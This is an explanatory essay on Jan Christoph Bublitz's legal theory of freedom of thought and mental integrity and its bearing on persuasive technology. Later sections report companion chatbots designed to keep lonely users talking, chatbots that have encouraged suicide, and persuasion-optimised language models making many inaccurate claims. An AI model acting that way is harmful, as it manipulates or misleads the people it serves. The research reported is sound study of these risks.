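# Jan Christoph Bublitz on manipulation by AI systems and persuasive technology

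## Which right does Bublitz say protects the mind from others?

Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, relies on an old right, freedom of thought, to protect the mind from others. His central claim is that the law should protect people's minds as seriously as their bodies. He works on criminal law, human rights and legal theory, and on where law overlaps with philosophy and cognitive science. According to a 2025 Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview, *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, he co-directs the Freedom of Thought Research Network and leads two research projects, one on brain devices that join human and artificial intelligence and one on the return of psychedelics to medicine.

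Little of this work concerns artificial intelligence. His University of Hamburg staff page, *Dr. Jan Christoph Bublitz*, lists publications up to about 2018 on forced psychiatric treatment, the manipulation of memories and drugs that improve exam performance. One article, written with Norbert Paulo, is about the manipulation of voters. Applying his position to a chatbot or a news feed therefore mostly means inferring from an account he built for other cases.

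### The legal terms

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a binding treaty, repeats the guarantee. The right has an inner side, which lawyers call the forum internum, and an outer side. The inner side covers thinking, believing and making up one's mind, before any of it reaches speech or conduct. The outer side covers acts such as worship, which a state may restrict for reasons like public safety. Lawyers call the inner side absolute because a state may not restrict it at all, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

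With most rights, a court asks two questions. If the police search a house, for example, it asks whether they interfered with the owner's privacy and, if so, whether they had a good enough reason. With an absolute right such as freedom of thought, the court asks only the first question, because no reason is good enough. The outcome then depends on what counts as an interference, and the law gives little guidance on that. In his chapter of Blitz and Bublitz's *The Law and Ethics of Freedom of Thought, Volume 1* (2021), Bublitz remarked that it is hard to find a single international case decided on freedom of thought, and that it may be the only human right without any real application.

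Ahmed Shaheed, the UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Religion or Belief, outlined the right more fully in a 2021 report. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) set out its four attributes in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*. Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts, or impermissibly alter their thoughts, and states should foster an environment in which people can think freely. Ligthart and colleagues are less sure of this last duty than of the three prohibitions. The third prohibition does not specify when manipulation is impermissible.

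Besides freedom of thought, there is a right to mental integrity, which Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights lists together with physical integrity. The European Court of Human Rights derives a similar protection from the right to private life and has applied it to damage to mental health. The right to mental integrity plausibly covers more of the mind than freedom of thought does, but it is usually a qualified right, so a state can justify some interferences with it. Neither right binds companies directly. As Bublitz points out in the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview, governments have to protect people from what companies do, so a complaint about a firm's software would normally have to rely on national or European legislation.

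### The argument of "Crimes Against Minds"

Bublitz wrote "Crimes Against Minds" (2014) with the criminal lawyer and philosopher Reinhard Merkel. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) call the article seminal, and much of the later debate about a legal right to mental integrity starts from it.

Bublitz and Merkel began by pointing out that the law protects the body systematically but the mind only piecemeal, having inherited the view that the two are separate. In principle, merely touching someone without consent can be an assault. But many countries compensate mental suffering only if it amounts to "nervous shock" or has physical symptoms, and a draft European code that Bublitz and Merkel cite counted damage to mental health as an injury only if it amounted to a medical condition.

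Bublitz and Merkel did not accept that the law of bodily injury already covers minds just because minds depend on brains, which are parts of bodies. Nobody can yet describe mental disorders adequately in physical terms, they argued, so treating a mental harm as a brain injury assumes an unproven theory and blurs distinctions that the law needs. The brain-based argument would also extend the law too far, since every conversation changes somebody's brain.

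The gap is widest when someone tampers with another person's decision. Bublitz and Merkel gave the example of a substance that stimulates appetite, and noted that food experts have accused some companies of adding such substances to their products. A customer who eats more as a result has suffered no illness or shock and may be content, so the law of bodily injury hardly applies. Yet someone else has changed what he wanted in a way he could not notice or resist. Bublitz and Merkel also found no country where the law of civil damages dealt with manipulation of the mind. They doubted that damages would deter it, because in much of Europe damages serve only to compensate.

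They concluded that the law should recognise a human right to mental self-determination. They based it on what makes someone a legal subject in the standard case, which is being a self-conscious, thinking person. They found human dignity, the more usual foundation, often vague in such debates, and they thought self-ownership sounded too much like owning things.

The right has a negative side, which is freedom from severe interference by others, and a positive side, which is freedom to change one's mind and mental states. The positive side helps explain Bublitz's interest in psychedelics. He credits campaigners for cognitive liberty, or sovereignty over one's own consciousness, with helping make room for today's medical research, and he asks whether that liberty extends beyond medicine. The negative side is the relevant one for manipulation, and Bublitz and Merkel sketched a new criminal offence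 to enforce it.

The argument shows a gap in the law more convincingly than it shows that a human right should fill it. A legislature could deal with the appetite stimulant through a rule on food additives, without declaring any human right. The right would add a reason why legislatures must act and a standard for judging the rules they write. Bublitz and Merkel conceded that phrases such as "negative interferences" with self-determination need much more explanation. They wrote that they were offering starting points and did not think an abstract definition could settle every case.

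### From a new right to an old one

Bublitz now says the law needs no new right. Other scholars have proposed "neurorights", new human rights aimed at technology that reads or alters the brain. In the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview, he calls the idea misguided. Freedom of thought and mental integrity are already law, so he thinks the proposal wrongly implies that existing rights are insufficient. He also argues that new rights might turn out weaker than existing ones, and that campaigning for them distracts from the harder job of interpreting and enforcing those already in place.

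Bublitz's present view is better described as a restatement than a reversal. He wants to protect the same interest, but now places it under Article 18, with mental integrity as a separate, related right. He and Merkel had already cited Article 18 and its absolute status in their 2014 article, and that year Bublitz also published a plea for the "renaissance of a forgotten fundamental right", meaning freedom of thought. Still, some readers took the 2014 article as a call for something new. The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones, in another chapter of Blitz and Bublitz, listed mental self-determination among several candidates for new rights to protect thought. Bublitz himself contributed a chapter on the "nascent" right to psychological integrity and mental self-determination to a handbook of new human rights in 2020.

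In 2014 Bublitz and Merkel wanted "thought" to include emotional states, because psychologists have shown how closely feeling and reasoning are connected. In his 2021 chapter Bublitz accepted the psychology but left emotions out, arguing that including them would create a freedom of emotion, which is a significantly different thing. On this later view, emotions matter only where tampering with them affects thinking. It seems to follow that a message that only makes someone lonely or anxious falls outside the absolute right to freedom of thought. The person would have to rely on the right to mental integrity, under which a state may weigh the harm against other interests. This is an inference from the two texts, but it matters for any technology that works mainly on mood.

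### Is the right absolute?

Bublitz's first argument that freedom of thought is an absolute right is historical. His chapter *‘The Mind and Conscience Are the Person’s Most Sacred Possessions’* (2025) traces Article 18 through the records of the UN Commission on Human Rights from 1947 to 1949. He also gave a lecture on the subject, which Nasseri reports in *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*. The lecture's main figure is Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher and diplomat who pressed for the explicit mention of thought. Malik held that human beings have an intellectual and spiritual life as well as material needs, and he warned that the modern state was putting psychological, economic and social pressure on that life. Bublitz reads the records to mean that the drafters intended the right to be absolute in the sense that no state could balance it against the state's ordinary interests.

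The drafters did not settle what a thought is, or which influences violate the right. Bublitz calls the result an "incompletely theorized agreement", the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for agreement on a principle without agreement on its details. Interpreters should then keep the right absolute, as the drafters agreed, and work out its scope, which the drafters left open.

The historical record contains "few pertinent remarks", according to the chapter's summary, and remarks by a few prominent delegates cannot show what the drafters would have said about cases they never discussed. Bublitz also relies on the Covenant itself, which allows limits only on the outward manifestation of religion or belief. He also cites the Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the treaty, which has said that freedom of thought permits no limitations whatsoever.

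Critics point to ordinary practices that an absolute right would seem to forbid. Courts order witnesses to remember and report what they saw. Psychiatrists treat some patients by force, often to change what they believe. Parents shape their children's minds for years. Bublitz has given two kinds of answer.

His general principle in the 2021 chapter was that the state may impose no duties about what anyone thinks, but he allowed for exceptions. A witness's duty to remember might be one, since the intrusion is trivial and the public interest in finding out the facts is strong. He also proposed a narrow exception for psychiatry. Doctors may intervene only if the patient cannot decide for herself, the treatment aims to repair serious deficits in her thinking, it serves her best medical interest, nothing less invasive would work, and the benefits outweigh the setbacks. The treatment must not mainly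 serve some other government purpose or imprint moral or political values on her. He suggested that absolute protection might be one reason courts use the right so little.

The lecture instead defines the right so that the hard cases fall outside it. Bublitz argues there that giving evidence is a general legal duty that happens to involve remembering, and that it need not interfere directly with the inner domain of thought. Freedom of thought also protects the conditions for thinking rationally. Treatment for severe psychosis may restore those conditions, in which case it may not interfere with the right's absolute core. Bublitz also says that states should promote the skills and knowledge people need in order to think, so the same reasoning would presumably cover education, though it fits good schools better than parents who teach dogma.

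This keeps the right absolute in name, but courts still weigh interests when they define what counts as an interference, and the weighing is harder to see there. In 2021 Bublitz called this effect "methodologically questionable, but practically inevitable", because the law leaves no later stage for a court to weigh those interests.

Sjors Ligthart, a Dutch legal scholar and one of Bublitz's co-authors in 2022, would rather admit the limits openly. In *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025), he argues that established human rights law does not make the right completely absolute and should not do so. He proposes a small number of implied limitations, which interpreters read into a right although its text contains none. They would apply only to some elements of the right and could not impair its essence.

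Bublitz and Ligthart also disagree about what a thought is. In *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?*, a reply to Bublitz, Ligthart (2025) defends a "Moderate" view, on which the right primarily covers thoughts with a major impact on how a person lives, such as political or philosophical convictions. He relies on the European Court of Human Rights' repeated statement that freedom of thought, conscience and religion covers only views of a certain "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Bublitz objects that this formula comes from disputes about outward conduct. Courts have reason to be strict when someone claims a privilege on grounds of belief, such as exemption from military service, whereas an unexpressed thought imposes no burden on anyone. Ligthart answers that a separate right protects the expression of thoughts, so when the Court applies its formula to "thought" under this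 article, it can hardly mean anything but inner thought.

Ligthart has the better argument about the wording of the European Convention, though he concedes that the Court has never used the formula to decide a case about inner thought. Bublitz has a stronger case under the Covenant, because the Human Rights Committee has described the right as covering thought "on all matters".

Bublitz and Ligthart are closer in practice than this suggests, because both accept that an absolute right may need narrow limits if courts are ever to use it. Bublitz would set the limit mainly by the seriousness of the interference, with the importance of the thought as one factor among several. Ligthart is open to such a threshold and compares it to the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, which is absolute but applies only above a minimum level of severity. Judges assess that level from all the circumstances,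 including the victim's age and health. The two still differ over minor preferences. Ligthart thinks the right would generally not cover a preference for tea over coffee, for example, but on Bublitz's approach a sufficiently intrusive way of changing that preference could still violate the right. Much commercial persuasion targets similarly minor preferences.

Hengameh Saberi, who commented on Bublitz's lecture, largely agreed with his reading of the law but doubted how much it achieves. Nasseri reports that she asked whether calling a right absolute secures what it is meant to protect, since even norms of the highest status face difficulties when several basic principles are at stake in one case.

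A case that Bublitz analysed in his 2021 chapter supports her view. In *Mockutė v. Lithuania*, doctors held a woman in a psychiatric hospital for almost two months, medicated her by force and used "psycho-corrective methods" to make her critical of her condition and of her spiritual meditation group. The European Court of Human Rights found that they had put pressure on her to change her religious beliefs. If the inner side of the right is absolute, that finding should have decided the case. Instead, the judges asked whether Lithuania had a justification, and did not mention the forum internum. Bublitz suspects they were avoiding a precedent that would have undermined forced psychiatric treatment altogether. The woman won because the treatment had no basis in Lithuanian law.

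## Where does he draw the line between legitimate influence and manipulation?

Bublitz draws his main line according to how an influence enters the mind. The hospital in the Mockutė case medicated its patient and also pressed her to change her beliefs. On his account, the drugs were a direct intervention because they reached her brain without passing through her senses, while anything the doctors said to her was an indirect one. He thinks the law should forbid direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and should presume that indirect ones are permissible. Some indirect influences are still wrongful, but these are much harder to identify.

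### Two routes into the mind

In "Crimes Against Minds", Bublitz and Merkel tentatively distinguished between indirect and direct interventions. Ligthart (2025) quotes the passage in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*. An indirect intervention is a stimulus that someone sees, hears, smells or feels, and that her mind then processes psychologically. This includes all conscious communication, as well as stimuli she perceives without noticing. A direct intervention, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain by any other route. Physics and chemistry mostly explain its effect, whereas explaining the effect of a sentence requires referring to what the listener heard.

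In *Why Means Matter*, Bublitz argued that how an influence reaches the mind matters because people have more control over some routes than others. Someone who hears a sales pitch can question it, compare it with what she already knows, or walk away, but she cannot do this with an electric current running through her brain. He also objected that direct interventions "misappropriate" the brain's mechanisms. Because he takes mental self-determination as the guiding principle, he concluded that the law should treat influences differently according to how much control people have over them. His presumption in favour of indirect influence applies above all to exercises of free speech.

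Bublitz calls the result a "normative—not ontological—dualism", in which the law would treat direct and indirect interventions differently without supposing that mind and brain are separate. He explained the point in a 2015 comment on the ethicists Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer, who reproduce it with their reply in *Moral Enhancement* (2015). They had described indirect interventions as changing thoughts and thereby the brain, and direct ones as changing the brain and thereby thoughts. Bublitz objected that every mental state has a neuronal correlate, so nobody can alter one before the other, and that even talking therapy starts with a physical process in the brain.

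Bublitz uses "direct" and "indirect" as technical labels that don't refer to speed. A stimulus is indirect if it comes through the outward senses and direct if it does not, with no degrees in between. He compared someone watching psychedelic patterns on a large screen with someone who takes a pill that produces the same visions. The patterns set off brain processes as soon as the light reaches the retina, while the body first has to digest and metabolise the pill. The screen is therefore more direct in the everyday sense, even though Bublitz classes it as indirect.

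Focquaert and Schermer proposed asking instead whether the person takes an active part. Cognitive behavioural therapy, for example, demands effort from the patient, whereas deep brain stimulation, which works through implanted electrodes, does not. Bublitz answered that a film about refugees may change its viewers' opinions while they watch passively, and that someone who takes LSD may work hard to make sense of the experience. He thought activity mattered mainly because it usually comes with control. A patient who adjusts her own brain stimulator is passive while the current works but remains in control. The stimulation becomes a problem when someone else adjusts it without her consent.

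Focquaert and Schermer agreed with most of this and said they would consider treating activity as one aspect of control. They still held that drugs leave more room for reflection than deep brain stimulation, although both are direct on Bublitz's definition. The exchange shows that the route is only a proxy for control. Bublitz accepted that the proxy relies on empirical assumptions and may have exceptions, and wrote that all such distinctions, including his own, have serious problems.

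### When words and images are wrongful

The right that Bublitz and Merkel proposed also covers indirect influence. It bars everyone from severe interference "by undermining mental control or exploiting pre-existing mental weaknesses". One of their examples was an online store that uses subliminal images. The images are an indirect intervention because the shopper perceives them through her eyes, but she cannot notice them and has little chance to resist. Bublitz therefore divides indirect interventions into those that reach conscious awareness and those that do not.

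Being aware of an influence does not guarantee control over it either. Bublitz gave the example of a heartbreaking story about refugees, which stirs emotions that its readers did not choose. He presumably does not want to ban such stories. In another passage that Ligthart quotes, he limited the right to mental integrity to protection against interferences that would be unreasonable "in a highly cooperative, interactive, and communicative society". People disappoint, anger and worry one another every day, and the law has to tolerate nearly all of it. Bublitz called distinguishing these everyday effects from impermissible ones the key challenge for such a right, and wrote that the law had not yet established the criteria.

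Bublitz named some relevant factors in the 2025 Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview. They are how aware people are of the intervention, how much control they have over it, whether it bypasses rational thinking, whether it respects people as self-controlled beings or exploits their weaknesses, and what its aims are. The interviewer had asked about brain-computer interfaces and enhancement technology, so applying these factors to advertising or software extends his answer. The extension is natural because he began with the general difficulty of separating persuasion from undue influence.

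Bublitz said that definitions will always depend on context and that there are many grey areas. He did not rank the criteria or say how many an influence must fail. The only firm rule he gave in the interview was a ban on using neurotechnology to intervene in people's minds without their consent, except in extraordinary circumstances.

His mention of aims is consistent with the 2015 comment, where he said that aims could not help to classify interventions. A therapist and a prescribing doctor may both aim to relieve anxiety, so one cannot tell from the aim which route they used. The aim can still affect whether they were entitled to use that route.

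In his 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, *Freedom of thought*, Shaheed used a different list: consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. Concealment largely matches Bublitz's concern with awareness. Unequal power overlaps with the exploitation of weakness, but a powerful company can influence someone who has no special weakness, and a friend can exploit a person's weakness without having power over them. Consent is missing from Bublitz's list, although his default ban depends on it.

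Harm is the clearest difference. Bublitz and Merkel thought that someone who secretly adds an appetite stimulant wrongs the customer even if the customer is content. Shaheed also distinguished "modification", which bypasses psychological processes to alter biological function, from "manipulation", which engages and controls those processes. This distinction is close to Bublitz's division between direct and indirect interventions.

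### One purchase, prompted in four ways

The following example does not come from Bublitz or Shaheed. A woman buys headphones for €150. In the first version, a seller truthfully explains that they will last longer than her old pair. In the second, the seller knows from its data that she shops on impulse when she cannot sleep, and sends an advert to her phone at three in the morning. In the third, the shop's website flashes an image too briefly for her to notice. In the fourth, a gaming headset makes her want the headphones by sending a weak current into her brain without her knowledge or consent. Suppose each method works.

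| | Argument | Timed advert | Hidden cue | Brain stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Direct |
| Control and awareness | High | Sees the advert, not the reason for its timing | Very little | None |
| Rational thinking | Engaged | Weakened | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Weakness | Not exploited | Her sleeplessness | A limit of everyone's perception | Her inability to sense the current |
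| Aim | A sale | A sale | A sale | A sale |
| Consent | Implied by listening | Doubtful | None | None |
| Concealment | None | Timing only | Complete | Complete |
| Unequal power | Slight | Large | Moderate | Large |
| Harm | None if she likes them | None if she likes them | None if she likes them | None if she likes them |

The argument meets every criterion, and the brain stimulation fails nearly all of them. Aim and harm do not distinguish the four versions. If the law prohibited only harmful influence, even the brain stimulation would be permissible whenever the customer was pleased with her headphones. The aim might matter if someone used the same timing to help her stop smoking.

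The hidden cue is an indirect influence because it enters through her eyes, like the argument, but it leaves her almost as little control as the current does. Since Bublitz treats control as the underlying criterion, he would presumably let it override the presumption in favour of indirect influence.

The timed advert is harder to judge. She sees it, understands it and could put the phone down, so she keeps much of her control. Yet the seller has deliberately exploited a weakness. Bublitz and Merkel present exploitation as an alternative to undermining control, which suggests that exploitation alone can be enough to violate their right. But they also required the interference to be severe, and selling someone a single pair of headphones hardly seems severe. The advert therefore probably doesn't violate their right, even though it clearly fails one of Bublitz's criteria.

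### Is the route a good test?

The philosopher Neil Levy holds that indirect interventions also often bypass people's psychological capacities and in general cause far more injustice, harm and inequality than direct ones. Jesper Ryberg draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on automatic thinking to argue that people quite often cannot control indirect influences. Ligthart reports both objections without taking a side.

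Bublitz's 2015 comment contains an answer to Ryberg's point. He suggested that even when people can't consciously control how they process a sight or sound, the whole system has more control over stimuli it evolved to process than over electricity or chemicals. This is plausible for faces and voices, but less convincing for stimuli that a company has tested and adjusted until they work, because the company may be relying on those evolved responses. Levy's point about total harm is compatible with Bublitz's distinction. Indirect influence may do more damage overall because it is much more common, while each direct intervention remains harder to justify.

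Ligthart's own objection is legal. Courts already accept that indirect means, such as threats of violence and defamatory statements in the press, can infringe the right to mental integrity. The standard examples of violations of freedom of thought, such as indoctrination and re-education camps, also work mainly through the senses. He therefore argues that directness should affect how strong a justification the state needs, not whether the right to mental integrity applies. An intervention that leaves a person less control is a more severe infringement and so needs a stronger justification.

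He mainly criticizes a proposal by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno under which the right would protect only against direct and harmful interventions. Bublitz does not limit the right in this way and could accept most of Ligthart's solution. But that solution would not work for an absolute freedom of thought, where directness would have to help define what counts as interference.

Douglas (2024) suggests in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* that a loss of control may not be what makes these interventions wrong. He imagines that you stimulate your sleeping housemate's brain without his consent, making his drug-induced dreams less gloomy. The housemate never remembers the dreams. You have not reduced his control over any aspect of himself or disturbed his rational thinking, but you still seem to have wronged him, at least mildly. The wrong does not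 depend on your controlling him either, since it would remain if the procedure were unreliable. If Douglas is right, Bublitz's criterion explains why many interventions are worse than others but does not fully explain why interventions are wrong.

Two more of Douglas's cases show how hard it is to draw the line. In one, you play the sleeper a buzzing sound that he unconsciously associates with good news. The sound works through a mental process, so a ban on purely physical means would miss it, yet playing it seems wrong for similar reasons. In the other, someone wears perfume on a date. The scent may bypass rational thought, but almost nobody objects. Bublitz could say that the sleeper has no chance to notice or resist the sound, while perfume is a reasonable part of social life. That answer is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about what is reasonable as well as on how the influence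 reaches the mind.

Douglas has since proposed a different line in *Protecting Minds* (2026), which defends a right against some influences that work through processes "insensitive to the reasons" bearing on the change they produce. Subliminal images can infringe this right, and so can loot boxes, randomised rewards in computer games that condition players to keep playing. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* makes the related proposal that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons, and so a right against all "nonrational" interventions on their thinking.

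These proposals use something like Bublitz's question about rational thinking as the main test. They need no special category for brain technology, and they explain the hidden cue better than his division of influences by route. But perfume is a hard case for them, and people disagree about which thought processes are rational. The right Douglas proposes protects only against significant changes. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, a short article about the book, Douglas (2026) suggested that the wrong may also depend on how important the altered mental state is to the person.

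### What the right rests on

Bublitz and Merkel thought it obvious that governments must not use brain technology to change people's beliefs and desires, and inferred that there must be a right against it. Douglas and Forsberg had earlier argued in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (2021) that this inference is too quick. Governments may have to avoid such interventions simply because they would usually cause more harm than good.

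They then develop three better arguments from hints in the existing literature. The first appeals to intuition. A barista who secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a gloomy customer's coffee seems to do something worse, or at least different, than one who secretly gives a wheezy customer asthma medicine. Yet both interfere with the customer's body to a similar degree. A duty not to interfere with minds would explain the difference.

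Their second argument is about consistency. People often base the right to bodily integrity on self-ownership or autonomy, and both seem to support protecting the mind at least as strongly as the body. Bublitz and Merkel had made the same point about self-ownership, though they did not base their own account on it.

The third argument is that technology could interfere with a mind without touching the body. Someone could in principle alter a sleeper's pain by holding magnets just above her scalp, and the law against unwanted touching would not cover this even if it covers drugs and implants. Douglas and Forsberg do not claim that these arguments conclusively justify the right, and they leave open a large grey area that includes placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria.

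The grey area affects how much the right would add to existing law. If the right covers only obvious cases such as secret drugging, the law on bodily integrity can already deal with many of them, and the case for a separate right depends heavily on technology that works without touching anyone. A broader right would protect people where the law on bodily integrity cannot, but it would need criteria that Bublitz has not ranked.

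### Can an absolute right forbid manipulation?

Even if manipulation were well defined, it might not belong under freedom of thought. Ligthart (2025) argues in *Enslaving Minds* that philosophers generally regard manipulation as a wrong that good reasons can sometimes outweigh. For example, a government might nudge people towards vaccination during an epidemic. An absolute right such as freedom of thought cannot sensibly forbid something that is sometimes justified. Ligthart adds that manipulation is also too narrow, since coercion and brain stimulation can violate freedom of thought without being manipulative.

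This objection is mainly directed at writers such as Susie Alegre and Simon McCarthy-Jones, who say freedom of thought includes a right against manipulation. Bublitz has a reply, which Ligthart himself sets out. In a 2024 article, Bublitz described human rights as protecting the mind in two layers, a qualified right to mental integrity and an absolute freedom of thought. Justified manipulation could then infringe mental integrity without violating freedom of thought.

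The reply works only if courts can tell which interventions belong in the absolute layer. ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, lists factors from the academic literature, including how severe the effect is, how much control the person retains, how vulnerable she is, and differences in power. Bublitz reviewed the brief, which does not mean he endorses the list.

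Ligthart suggests looking for exploitation instead. International law already bans slavery and servitude absolutely, and he thinks the wrong lies in treating a person as an object for someone else's use. He borrows three conditions from the legal scholar Marija Jovanovic's work on modern slavery: the exploiter abuses a vulnerability, gains excessively from it, and does so over time. A deliberately addictive game that ruins its players' health and finances might meet all three. An app that uses similar weaknesses to help people stop smoking probably would not, because the gain is not excessive. Ligthart doubts that the third condition is always necessary, since secretly giving someone a love drug just once would seem to violate freedom of thought.

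Bublitz counts the exploitation of weakness among his criteria, so his position overlaps with Ligthart's. They differ over consent. Bublitz's default ban applies only to interventions without consent, whereas Ligthart suggests that consent might be irrelevant to severe exploitation of the mind, as it is to slavery. This would protect users who click "agree" without a real choice, but it would also override the choices of some people who knew what they were accepting.

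The single advert at three in the morning would not qualify under the proposed conditions. Ligthart thinks the answer could change if a company kept targeting someone's emotional states until she damaged her finances. A court would then have to decide whether the company's gain was excessive compared with her loss. Ligthart concedes that this weighing fits awkwardly with an absolute right.

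## What does his view imply for recommender systems, targeted messages and chatbots?

Bublitz has said little directly about news feeds, targeted adverts or chatbots. Nasseri's account of Bublitz's lecture on the absolute right mentions AI mainly as a way to analyse neural signals. His most direct comments are in part of a keynote, one example in an interview and a couple of short social media posts.

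Bublitz gave the keynote at an online summit on brain technology in July 2026. According to a summary by the organiser, the Open Knowledge Foundation (2026), he valued freedom of thought because democracy needs citizens who form their own judgements and because thinking is central to human flourishing. He traced how people have used tools to think, and how tools such as Google and social media have shifted the balance between augmenting free thought and diminishing it. He contrasted "using AI to think better" with "letting AI think for you". In his view, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could make people better thinkers by supplying knowledge, discussing ideas and challenging opinions, but they could also lead people to outsource their thinking entirely.

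Outsourcing is a different worry from manipulation, because manipulation requires someone who acts on another person's mind, whereas people can outsource their thinking without anyone interfering with them. A student who copies a chatbot's argument into her essay gets what she asked for, and the argument may be a good one. Manipulation can also occur without outsourcing, since a manipulative chatbot could keep her thinking hard for hours.

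If nobody has altered the student's thoughts against her will, the ban on impermissible alteration does not apply, so Bublitz's strongest legal tool does little about outsourcing. The right that he and Merkel proposed even includes the freedom to change one's own mental states, which presumably covers leaving some of the work to a machine. That leaves the state's duty to foster an environment for free thinking, the part of the right that Bublitz and his co-authors were least sure about. Manipulation and outsourcing may still be connected, since someone who accepts a chatbot's answers without checking them has less control over any influence they contain.

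The ODIHR brief on freedom of thought and AI raises the same worry. In an October post, Bublitz (2025) wrote that he was honoured to have contributed and liked how it applies freedom of thought to social media, although the text is the office's own. The brief reports a decline in critical thinking among people who use generative AI, but it relies mainly on press articles about the research. It also accepts that AI could help education, for example by adapting lessons to each pupil or reaching underserved areas, provided that schools first understand how it affects the way pupils learn thinking skills.

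ODIHR considers it more urgent to regulate companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships. It warns that young people and people with mental health problems are at particular risk, and that some chatbots have encouraged suicide. Companion chatbots fit Bublitz's criteria better than outsourcing does, because a company that designs one to keep a lonely user talking exploits a weakness. But if the chatbot changes only how the user feels, his 2021 view of emotions suggests that the user would have to rely on the weaker right to mental integrity.

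### Finding out what people want

In his Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview, Bublitz described someone who plays a game or browses the web while a device monitors her brain activity. The software subtly tests her reactions to stimuli such as red cars. He said this was already technically feasible and could reveal desires that people themselves have not fully understood, which companies could use for personalised advertising and other forms of influence.

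On Bublitz's view, a company may wrong a user before it shows her any advert if it reveals her thoughts without her consent, which one of the red lines he proposed in the interview forbids. He would presume the advert itself permissible, because it is an indirect intervention, unless it undermined her control or exploited a weakness.

Most advertisers have no brain recordings and infer preferences from clicks, pauses and purchases. It is unclear how far Bublitz's objection extends to them. After the keynote he argued that companies should not use data about thoughts commercially, but the discussion concerned neurotechnology. If "data about thoughts" included every inference from browsing, his rule would rule out much of online advertising. His emphasis on control offers one way to distinguish the cases, since people can usually decide what to click but not how their brains respond to a red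 car. The distinction is not sharp, because people also leave traces online without thinking about it and cannot control what a company infers from them.

### Does targeting by personality work?

At the end of October 2025, Bublitz shared a study that he called interesting because it puts the effectiveness of personalised advertising in question. *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 41 studies from marketing, psychology and computer science. In psychological targeting, software first predicts someone's personality from the traces they leave online, and the advertiser then adapts the message to that personality. The paper examines each step and then the whole process.

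They found that digital footprints predict only about 5% of the variance between people's personality scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between predicted and actual scores. These predictions reduce the typical error by only about 2.5% compared with guessing that everyone has an average personality.

The second step depends on the first. If adverts matched to people's true personalities sold ten extra items per thousand viewers, then in a simple linear model, adverts matched to predictions this weak would sell about two extra. The actual benefit is probably smaller still, because Perla and colleagues found that personality-tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour. They also found that the accuracy a study reported depended mainly on how rigorous its methods were, not on the type of model or data. Once they controlled for flaws in design and evaluation, the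 combined effect approached zero.

Earlier evidence had looked much stronger. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, a 2017 paper, described three field experiments that reached over 3.5 million people. Adverts matched to people's extraversion or openness to experience produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These increases are relative, so if two people in ten thousand normally buy a product, a 50% increase means that three do.

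The meta-analysis weakens the argument that companies and political campaigns can already steer people by targeting their personalities. It also matters within Bublitz's framework, because he and Merkel required an interference to be severe, and a message that barely changes anyone's behaviour is hard to call severe, however sinister the method. Bublitz did not draw this conclusion in his post.

Even a tiny effect might decide a close election if a campaign reaches millions of voters. That is a reason to regulate campaigns, but it fits badly with an individual right, which protects each voter's mind separately. The objection to collecting the data is stronger because it does not depend on whether the adverts work. Yet the 5% figure weakens this objection too, because a company that guesses so poorly has learned little about anyone's personality. The meta-analysis dealt only with digital footprints,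 however, and brain recordings might reveal more.

A poor result for personality targeting does not mean that all personalisation fails. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) reviewed 53 experiments on personalised advertising more broadly. It found a small advantage for personalised adverts that did not vary with age or gender, according to *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study* in the trade publication MediaCat. The seller who times an advert for a customer's sleepless nights uses her habits, not her personality, so the results of Perla and colleagues do not show that this would fail.

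### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot, unlike an advert, can answer a person's objections. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much such conversations change political opinions (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Bublitz himself has not compared their results with his criteria.

Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and then gave their ratings again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's position on average, and those who had initially disagreed moved 15.2. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and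 42% of the effect remained.

Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on data that also included age, gender and political views, or used a second model to choose the replies most likely to persuade that person. On average these methods added 0.43 points, and none added more than one point.

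Facts and evidence helped much more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to provide information shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than the instruction to be persuasive.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points. With that combination, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six, of which 16% were inaccurate. A participant therefore saw six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one. The inaccuracies seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one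 model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

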